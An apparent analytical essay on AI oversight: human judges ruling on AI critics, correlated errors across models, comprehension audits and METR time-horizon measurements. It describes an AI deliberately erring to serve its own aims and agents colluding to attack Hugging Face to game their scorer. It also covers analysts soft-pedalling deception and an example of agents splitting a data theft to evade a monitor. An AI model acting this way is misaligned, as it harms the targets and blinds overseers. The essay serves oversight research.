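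The method also has limits when AI is far ahead. If each person is right with probability $h$, the AI is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

$$ha + h(1-a)h + (1-h)ah$$

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements in which the second person chooses correctly. If people are right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent, the combination is right almost 83 per cent of the time, better than either alone. But if the AI improves to 98 per cent, the combination reaches only about 90 per cent, because people overrule many more good answers than bad ones. People who are right 70 per cent of the time stop adding to average accuracy once the AI is right more than about 84 per cent of the time.

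A company might accept that loss to guard against deliberate deception. An AI that is right 98 per cent of the time could choose to be wrong in the 2 per cent of cases where a mistake serves its own aims. In this example, the two people would still catch about half of those errors.

### How much a fallible judge adds to a good critic

A calculation shows how much depends on the human judge when an AI critic looks for the mistakes.

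Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 answers, of which 100 are flawed. The critic flags 90 per cent of the flawed answers and 10 per cent of the sound ones, so the judge sees 90 true objections and 90 false ones. If the judge upholds 70 per cent of the true objections and 30 per cent of the false ones, the company rejects 63 of the 100 flawed answers along with 27 sound ones, and 70 per cent of its rejections are right.

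| How the company decides | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything the critic flags | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| Judge decides correctly 70% of the time | 63 of 100 | 27 of 900 | 70% |
| Judge decides correctly 58% of the time | 52 of 100 | 38 of 900 | 58% |
| Judge tosses a coin | 45 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 50% |

After a debate, judges were right about 70 per cent of the time in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues and about 58 per cent of the time in the one by Carro and colleagues. These figures may not apply to rulings on a critic's objections, but they are the range that experiments have found.

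Even the 70 per cent judge lets through 27 flawed answers that the critic had found, but the company keeps 63 sound answers that it would otherwise have thrown away. That is a good exchange for advertisement drafts, but not if each flawed answer is a security hole. When a missed flaw could be disastrous, it would be safer to redo everything the critic flags and use the judge only to decide what to redo first.

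The results also depend on how common flaws are. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are flawed, the same critic raises 9 true objections and 99 false ones. The judge, who is right 70 per cent of the time, then rejects about 6 flawed answers and 30 sound ones, so about 17.5 per cent of the rejections are right. For 70 per cent of them to be right again with the same judge, the critic would have to flag fewer than 1 per cent of the sound answers. As AI makes fewer mistakes, its critics therefore need to raise far fewer false alarms.

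A skilled proposer could make the judge worse than chance. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers are flawed, and the proposer's replies lead the judge to uphold only 40 per cent of the true objections and 60 per cent of the false ones. The company would then reject 36 flawed answers and 54 sound ones, and would do better to ignore the judge.

The judge's accuracy will also vary from one objection to the next. Bowkis and colleagues note that most oversight methods assume one person can rule clearly and correctly on each small part of a problem. But some parts are matters of judgement on which experts may disagree, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a different model is scheming. Dividing the problem still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

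### Testing whether people understand what they approve

All of these experiments used questions with known answers. A laboratory that approves AI-written research usually has no answer key, so it can't easily measure how often its judges are right. It could at least find out whether the judges understand the work.

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* because they worry that people will keep approving AI work they no longer understand. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development. By Anthropic's definition, this means that the AI completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person could do all three without understanding the result.

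In an audit, independent specialists would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it before telling the people responsible. Soon after telling them, the specialists would hold a meeting like an oral examination, so that nobody had time to cram. The staff would explain how the work was designed, why they made the main decisions, what the results were and how it could fail. They could use AI to find and display documents but not to answer the questions.

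For each important aspect of the work, at least one person would have to show that they understood it when they approved it. Nobody would have to explain more about a model's internals than the field as a whole understands. If a team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team fixed the problem. After repeated failures, a department could lose its authority to release anything. Individuals would face no punishment for failing, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know.

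The auditors would examine only a sample of the work. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in twenty would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. The method is therefore better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than at finding a single project that nobody understood.

Comprehension audits are an untested proposal, and comprehension is only one of the things a good judge needs. The participants who checked GPT-4's legal arguments could probably have explained those arguments quite well by the end of their research, yet many had become more confident in wrong answers. Auditors with the expertise to see the flaw might catch such mistakes, but auditors who found the same argument convincing could pass the whole team.

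There is no documented use of scalable oversight protocols in production at frontier laboratories, so the published figures for human judges come mostly from online participants answering test questions, not from the people who decide whether to release an AI. Laboratories could learn more by measuring how accurately their staff judge disputes between AI systems during real work.

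## Whether AI systems that check one another fail independently

A human judge can rule on a flaw only after someone has pointed it out. In a minimal-trust architecture, AI critics are mostly responsible for pointing out flaws. Using several critics helps because one may notice what another misses, but only if their failures are at least partly independent. Similarly, a second engine protects an aircraft if a fan blade breaks in the first, but not if contaminated fuel reaches both.

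AI critics can fail together through correlated error, which requires no bad intent, or through collusion. The two need different remedies. If two critics learned the same false statement about a drug from the same textbooks, a critic with different knowledge might correct them. More knowledge won't help against collusion, because a colluding critic has already detected the flaw but has no incentive to report it.

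### Ten critics with one blind spot

Suppose each of ten critics catches 30 per cent of the flaws in AI-written work. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss a given flaw is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3 per cent, so together they catch about 97 per cent.

Now suppose that one flaw in five is invisible to all of them. For each critic to keep its average of 30 per cent, it must catch 37.5 per cent of the other flaws. Together the ten critics then catch

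$$0.8\times(1-0.625^{10})\approx 0.79$$

of all flaws, and adding more critics can never raise this above 80 per cent.

| Number of critics | Flaws caught if critics are independent | Flaws caught if one in five is invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 60% |
| 10 | 97% | 79% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 80% |

A developer who tested the critics one at a time would see no difference between the two groups. Comparing them in pairs would reveal only a weak correlation, about 0.11 between two critics with the blind spot, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always succeed and fail together.

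Real models show a similar pattern. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports how often 15 leading models all answered the same question incorrectly. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46. From that figure, a standard statistical model predicted that all 15 would fail on about one question in 900. They all failed on 16 of 480 questions, or one in 30. On a harder set, they all failed on 6 of 200 questions, six times the predicted rate. These counts are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap, which remained with only one model from each developer.

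### How alike the mistakes are

Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so researchers have to separate shared mistakes from shared knowledge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, do this by comparing two models' observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the agreement expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

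$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82 per cent of the questions. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, $\kappa$ is 0.5, and they are both wrong on 5.5 per cent of the questions instead of 1 per cent. For questions with more than two options, $\kappa$ counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also accounts for the probability that each model assigns to each option.

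Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models, sorted them into five groups by ability and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models of similar size or design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for those similarities. One model from Google and one from the company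 Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. Buying models from different companies may therefore not ensure that their errors are independent.

Both studies probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer more often than if they guessed at random. The answer key may also contain mistakes, in which case accurate models would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, and errors would look more alike as models improve.

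Later work has measured what this similarity does to panels of AI judges. If every pair of $n$ judges has an error correlation of $\rho$, averaging their verdicts reduces error about as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent verdicts. With a correlation of 0.4, nine judges are worth 2.1 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a real panel of nine was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and that no method of weighting the nine verdicts could produce a third.

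*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that choosing leading models from different companies as judges did little to make their errors independent. The error correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and a less accurate one that anyone can download was only 0.07. Adding five of these less accurate models to a panel of six leading ones increased the panel's equivalent number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8.

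Shared errors may be a particular problem on big-picture questions, whose answers aren't known until late. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three forecasts together were worth about 1.2 independent ones. Earlier research on human forecasters, which used different questions, typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone makes all the forecasts wrong in the same direction.

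However, some evidence suggests that the best models don't always fail together. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best-performing models in its comparison, while most of the weaker models had correlations of about 0.9 with one another. The comparison covered only 62 tasks, so the true correlation between Claude and Gemini could be as high as 0.36.

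Models' errors can become more similar even as shared failures become rarer. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper, divides a model's errors into those it shares with other models and those peculiar to it, and assumes that progress removes the second kind faster. Suppose a model is wrong on 20 per cent of questions, including 4 per cent that every model gets wrong. A later model is wrong on 5 per cent, including 3 per cent that every model gets wrong. Shared failures are rarer, but checking by other models also helps less. At best, it could cut the earlier model's error rate from 20 per cent to 4, but it can cut the later model's only from 5 per cent to 3.

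### AI judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues also had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's actual accuracy. For example, one judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 per cent correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

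Kim and colleagues explain how an AI judge can misgrade another model without any loyalty between the two. If both make the same mistake, the judge will mark it as correct. If the model is right where the judge is wrong, the judge will mark the correct answer as a mistake. Judges in their study therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. This is a problem for nested oversight, where each supervisor has to assess a system slightly stronger than itself.

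A supervisor that makes different mistakes from its student is also a better teacher. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger models improved more on tasks where the two models in a pair had made less similar mistakes before training.

In these tests, the judges relied only on their own knowledge. In a debate, an opposing critic might have shown them where they were wrong, unless the critic shared their mistaken belief.

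### Agents that were supposed to work alone

AI agents have already coordinated on a large scale. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. OpenAI gave the outside investigators access to its records. They included Cotra, who told the story of the eight-year-old with a company to run.

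Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They shared an interest in getting a passing score anyway, and most of those that joined the attack did so to learn how the scoring worked. The participants divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Many acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their instructions. METR found one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

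Five of the six conditions that Drexler expects to make collusion easier were present to some degree. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal model, and they had similar aims. They could communicate freely. They dealt with one another repeatedly over several days and could see what others had posted. Each agent could also see from the messages that many others were in the same position. Finally, an agent that refused to join didn't stop the rest.

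The missing condition was a small number of participants. Drexler expects collusion to be harder in larger groups, since more agents might expose it. In this case, the larger number made the group more capable. A large number of agents protects against collusion only if an agent that objects can stop the others or alert someone who can.

None of the agents tried to alert a person, and METR's search found no more than six that considered it. If each of the 1,200 had independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the others, the chance that none did would have been about one in 170,000. Some agents wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. Although the agents coordinated the attack, their silence may have been correlated error, because copies of the same model could all fail to report for the same reasons without agreeing to keep quiet.

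The investigation had a similar weakness. There was too much material for people to read, so METR analysed it using agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran the other 5 per cent or so of the agents in the attack. METR found that these AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an analyst failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because the other agents had approved the behaviour. METR had no specific evidence that the analysts were lying but could not rule it out.

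The incident can't show whether a critic from another developer, trained to expose a proposer's faults, would have joined the attack or reported it. Nearly all the agents were the same model, all came from one company, and none had the job of catching another. They were also mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, and METR found little reasoning about deceiving people. The attack shows that AI agents can organise themselves on a large scale when most of the conditions favour it. It also shows that a developer can wrongly believe its agents are isolated, which matters for any design that relies on restricted communication.

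### When harmless parts add up to harm

Checking each component separately would not solve this problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies how to predict a model's behaviour from its internal workings. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, considers making a model safe by examining one artificial neuron at a time. Every neuron would pass, because a single neuron is too simple to deceive anyone. The model could still be deceptive, because deception depends on how the neurons interact. A system built from harmless pieces is therefore safe only if the pieces cannot coordinate.

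The account is about parts inside one model, but the same reasoning applies to a group of AI agents. Suppose one agent backs up a customer database, another connects to an outside server for software updates, and a third deletes old activity records. Each action alone would look like routine maintenance to a monitor, but together the three agents could steal the database and remove the evidence. To catch them, a monitor has to see all three actions and know how they are connected.

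### What independence costs

The most direct way to make critics more independent is to use different models, even if some of them are weaker. The ten critics with a shared blind spot catch 79 per cent of flaws between them. Replacing five of them with critics that each catch only 15 per cent of flaws, but that fail independently and have no blind spot, raises the total to 88 per cent.

Weaker critics help here because a single objection is enough to draw attention to a flaw. But they can make a group less accurate if it decides by majority vote. Suppose one judge is right 90 per cent of the time, two others are each right 65 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right only 83 per cent of the time, so it would be better to follow the best judge alone.

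Independent critics also make independent mistakes about sound work. Suppose each of ten critics wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound answers. People have to review 5 per cent of the sound answers if the critics all flag the same ones, but 40 per cent if their mistakes are independent. A human judge who is often wrong will then reject many sound answers.

Training critics on different data could remove some of the errors they share. *Three Ceilings* cites research that traces similarities between models to overlapping training text, training on other models' outputs, and similar methods for shaping their behaviour. If developers kept their training text separate, each would have less of it and would probably produce less capable models. Changing a model's internal design may not be enough, according to a preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues.

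Developers could also reward critics more for finding flaws that others miss. For example, if ten critics find the same flaw, each could receive a tenth of what a critic would receive for finding it alone. This would encourage critics to look where others don't, but it might also encourage obscure objections that waste the judge's time. Developers also can't reward a critic for finding a flaw unless someone can confirm that the flaw is real.

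A developer can test whether a group of critics still has a blind spot by planting flaws and counting how many get past every critic. If the critics together catch all of 300 planted flaws, they probably miss fewer than 1 per cent of flaws of that kind. But people can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, so the test may not reveal a blind spot they share with the critics.

Giving critics different information makes it harder for them to coordinate, and a mistake in one set of records won't mislead them all. But each critic then has less information. In the drug programme, one critic might see only the laboratory results and another only the patients' hospital records. A slight rise in liver enzymes might look harmless in either set alone but alarming in both together, so each critic could miss a danger that a critic with both sets could catch.

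## Whether AI expertise is still mainly short-horizon

The argument that big-picture questions are easier to oversee assumes that AI systems are furthest ahead of people on work that developers can score quickly. This assumption was more plausible when AI could finish only brief tasks. By November 2026, the best models could reportedly complete tasks that would take a skilled person about a week.

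Whether that weakens the premise depends on how soon people can tell if the work is good. The best-known measurements of AI progress come almost entirely from tasks whose results can be checked quickly.

### How METR measures task length

METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, tests AI agents on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each agent then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time $t$ that people needed. One way to write the curve is

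$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

Here $h$ is the *50% horizon*, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The *80% horizon* is the shorter task length at which the same curve predicts success 80% of the time.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, the curve would give the model a 76% chance of completing a four-hour task, a 36% chance of completing a 32-hour task, and a 99% horizon of only about four minutes.

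METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. In a January 2026 METR note, one of the researchers behind the measure estimated that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The four-minute figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a long 50% horizon isn't very reassuring when a decision requires every input to be right.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

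### How fast the horizon is growing

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and used it to estimate that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent horizons by up to about 20%.

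In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported new results from METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a working month of 167 hours in a little over seven months. METR originally projected that milestone for 2030. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' spending on computing power.

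METR warned in May that its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Estimating a model's horizon requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and METR had few tasks long enough for the best models to fail. If a test contained only five tasks longer than 16 hours, for example, a model able to do half of all such tasks would have a 19 per cent chance of passing at least four, which would make it look much stronger than it was.

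The uncertainty was already large before Mythos. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's estimated horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR also had to estimate the length of most of the longer tasks because it lacked timings from people. The November update added longer tasks, which should help, but the trend over several years is still much better established than the horizon of any one model.

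### Long tasks that a computer can score

A developer can let an AI attempt thousands of week-long programming tasks and reward the attempts that pass automatic tests. The January note says of METR's own tasks that anything a computer can grade can also become a training exercise.

If the premise is true, we should therefore expect rapid growth in METR's horizons. That growth would weaken the premise only if the longer tasks also required judgement that nobody could score soon afterwards. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that automatic scoring tends to reduce "task open-endedness, and the need for sensible value judgments". METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people assess their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

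AI can be weak even at tasks that are quick to score. According to the January note, horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Anyone can see at once whether a click has opened the right window, so slow feedback can't explain that weakness.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another case, based on a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each 1 per cent improvement in training time had taken people about $2,500 of work. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while at the human rate $10,000 of work would have produced about 4 per cent.

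METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and developers have since released stronger models. But the contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Choosing which idea to try next takes judgement even when the result is a measured time, and the contest's maintainer found many of the AI ideas unoriginal. The gap can therefore be narrow even on questions with quick results.

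### Agents doing real work at OpenAI and Anthropic

Company data cover work that is messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI found that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had still needed human intervention, Help Net Security reported in September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), updated in November, estimates how often agents succeeded on their own.

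| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the middle of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This implies a doubling time of about five months, which is not far from METR's, though the estimate is very rough because each month has only two points. The October horizon is much shorter than the one reported for Astra on METR's tasks, at about a twentieth of a working week.

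Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is far messier than the tests, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than projections from METR's chart implied. An AI's 50% horizon can rise quickly while its 80% horizon hardly moves if the AI improves most on the tasks it usually fails.

These figures support the premise less than they seem to. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Programmers can usually test such code quickly, so the agents did worst on work where feedback should be plentiful. The intervention figure is also hard to interpret as evidence that people still have better judgement, because a person who intervenes may be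 supplying a missing password rather than correcting a bad research decision.

Outsiders have had more access at Anthropic but can publish less. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and concluded that AI development was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. They measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, which can't show whether AI had become equally useful for choosing what to research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

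### Research questions without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested research judgement more directly. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike what it has seen before.

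An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on AI use, further money for computing, and internet access. It could not look up the answers because nobody had published them. The original authors graded its two papers 2 and 1 on the conference's scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 research collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had doubted the agents could do it. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors.

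When early results were disappointing, the agents rejected promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents ended with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. In the second project, the agent tried a few detection methods, then argued that no such method could work. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap".

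The agents sent their drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the same problems as the human experts, but mixed them with minor objections. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. When outside AI reviewing tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient.

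This is partly good news for minimal-trust architectures, because the critics found flaws that a person could have acted on. But the reviewer was given only bad papers, so the experiment can't show whether it would have recognised a good one. Its ratings were also too high, mostly a "weak reject" for work that the experts rejected outright.

The result fits the claim that AI is weaker where success is a matter of judgement, but it has clear limits. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the team were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. The original authors had also spent months on their papers. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, but they have not reported results for more recent models such as GPT-6 Astra.

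The tasks were both long and hard to score, so either feature might explain the failures. Some of the agents' mistakes, such as forgetting instructions or mismanaging a deadline, seem to result from the tasks' length. Evidence from short tasks that require judgement can help separate the two explanations.

### Short tasks that call for judgement

Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two results from a report in MIT Technology Review. Models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

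Reading and grading an argument needn't take long, so task length probably doesn't explain the second result. Together with the week-long software tasks, that result suggests that AI struggles more with judgement than with long tasks. It is some of the best support for the premise, because philosophy is one of Carlsmith's main examples of work that people can't check by experiment.

If models grade philosophical arguments worse than people do, they will make poor critics of such arguments. A human judge would then get little help from AI in catching a mistake, even though the capability gap would be small or reversed. METR's comparison also depends on some human standard for a good grade, and Carlsmith doubts that people have a reliable one.

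### Predicting which ventures will raise money

Evidence from forecasting suggests that AI expertise is no longer mainly short-horizon. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and language models to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. All 30 were still collecting money in the autumn of 2025, so nobody could know or look up the outcome. Forecasters saw a summary of about 500 words for each project, which left out the project's name and the amount raised so far.

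Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for $30\times29=870$ comparisons per model. The researchers also divided the comparisons among 346 managers and combined their choices into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without help from technology.

The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the final order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. If $d$ is the number of places by which a forecaster misplaced a project, the correlation for $n$ projects is

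$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

| Forecaster | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| The best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| The managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| The worst investor | 0.04 | about 52% |

By this formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro's typical error was about six places and the best investor's about nine. Random ordering would give about twelve.

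Csaszar and colleagues found that no combination of people and AI outperformed the best model. *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026), a University of Michigan account, reports that adding human judgement lowered accuracy. By a rough calculation, if the managers' errors were unrelated to the model's and both rankings counted equally, the combined correlation would be about 0.62, lower than the model's alone. A human judge who overruled the model whenever a venture sounded unpromising could lower accuracy in a similar way.

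The best model's lead over the best person is less certain than the table suggests. With only 30 projects, the difference had a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The best of 19 models is also more likely to have been lucky than the best of three investors. However, several versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71, and the advantage over the managers was much clearer. These models all came out in 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

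The study is evidence against the idea that business judgement is naturally safe from AI. It is weaker evidence about big-picture questions, because feedback on Kickstarter projects is quick and plentiful. Each campaign ends within weeks, and thousands of earlier ones have left a public record of what people chose to fund. A model can learn from that record even though the outcome of the next campaign is unknown. A government considering the first treaty to license AI training has no such record.

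### From months to decades

An AI system has also won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public contest in forecasting current events. The contest's questions resolve within months, which is slower than a programming test but much faster than a twenty-year strategy. The win still shows that AI can weigh incomplete evidence about politics and economics, which many long-term questions require.

How much of this skill carries over to longer horizons depends on the question. A forecaster who knows how often governments leave treaties can use that rate to forecast the next year or the next twenty. An AI could also break a distant question into nearer ones, as Christiano expected. But if small errors grow with time, as Barak and Edelman argue, an AI's advantage in forecasting a season ahead may mostly disappear when it forecasts a decade ahead.

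Forecasting contests can't easily settle whether AI expertise is still mainly short-horizon, because long-range questions produce so few results. Suppose two forecasters are right 60 and 65 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are unrelated. They would each have to answer about 750 questions before the expected difference between their scores was twice its standard error. A forecaster can collect that many results from short-range questions in a few years. With twenty-year questions, nobody would have a score for the first twenty years, and a single war or financial crash could decide hundreds of answers at once.

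Strategic advice also involves comparisons that a contest can't score. A contest can score forecasts of whether a country will sign a treaty by December. But if the country signs, nobody will see what would have happened had it refused, so no later event can fully settle whether signing was wise. AI's success on forecasts and its failure on research papers are both only indirect evidence about such questions.

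### Findings that would refute the premise

The premise compares two gaps between AI and people, so it could stay true even if AI improved greatly at strategy. If AI moved ahead of people on big-picture questions but even further ahead in programming, the gap would still be smaller on big-picture questions. That gap might still be too wide for people to oversee AI's work on those questions.

The most direct test would measure how AI's advantage over people changes with feedback delay. Researchers could give the same people and models similar questions that resolve after a week, a month, a year and three years. They would have to match the questions for difficulty and for the amount of past evidence, since otherwise differences in AI's lead might only reflect how well documented the subjects are. If the premise is right, AI's lead should shrink as the delay grows. A lead that stayed the same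 or widened would be strong evidence against the premise, at least for delays of up to three years.

Developers could extend Clymer's idea of withholding later text from a model to longer delays. They could train a model only on text written before 1990, ask it which treaties and industrial policies would succeed over the next twenty years, and compare its answers with forecasts that experts made at the time. If it beat the experts by as much as current models beat people at programming, that would be strong evidence against the premise that AI expertise is still mainly short-horizon. A failure would be less informative, because a model trained on so little text would probably be weaker at everything.

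For research, the decisive test would be to repeat the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues with newer models and many more questions. The premise would fail in this field if the original authors regularly judged the agents' work to be far better than their own, by a margin as wide as AI's lead on tasks that a computer can score. If the agents only produced acceptable papers, that would show they had caught up with human researchers, but AI could still be much further ahead elsewhere.
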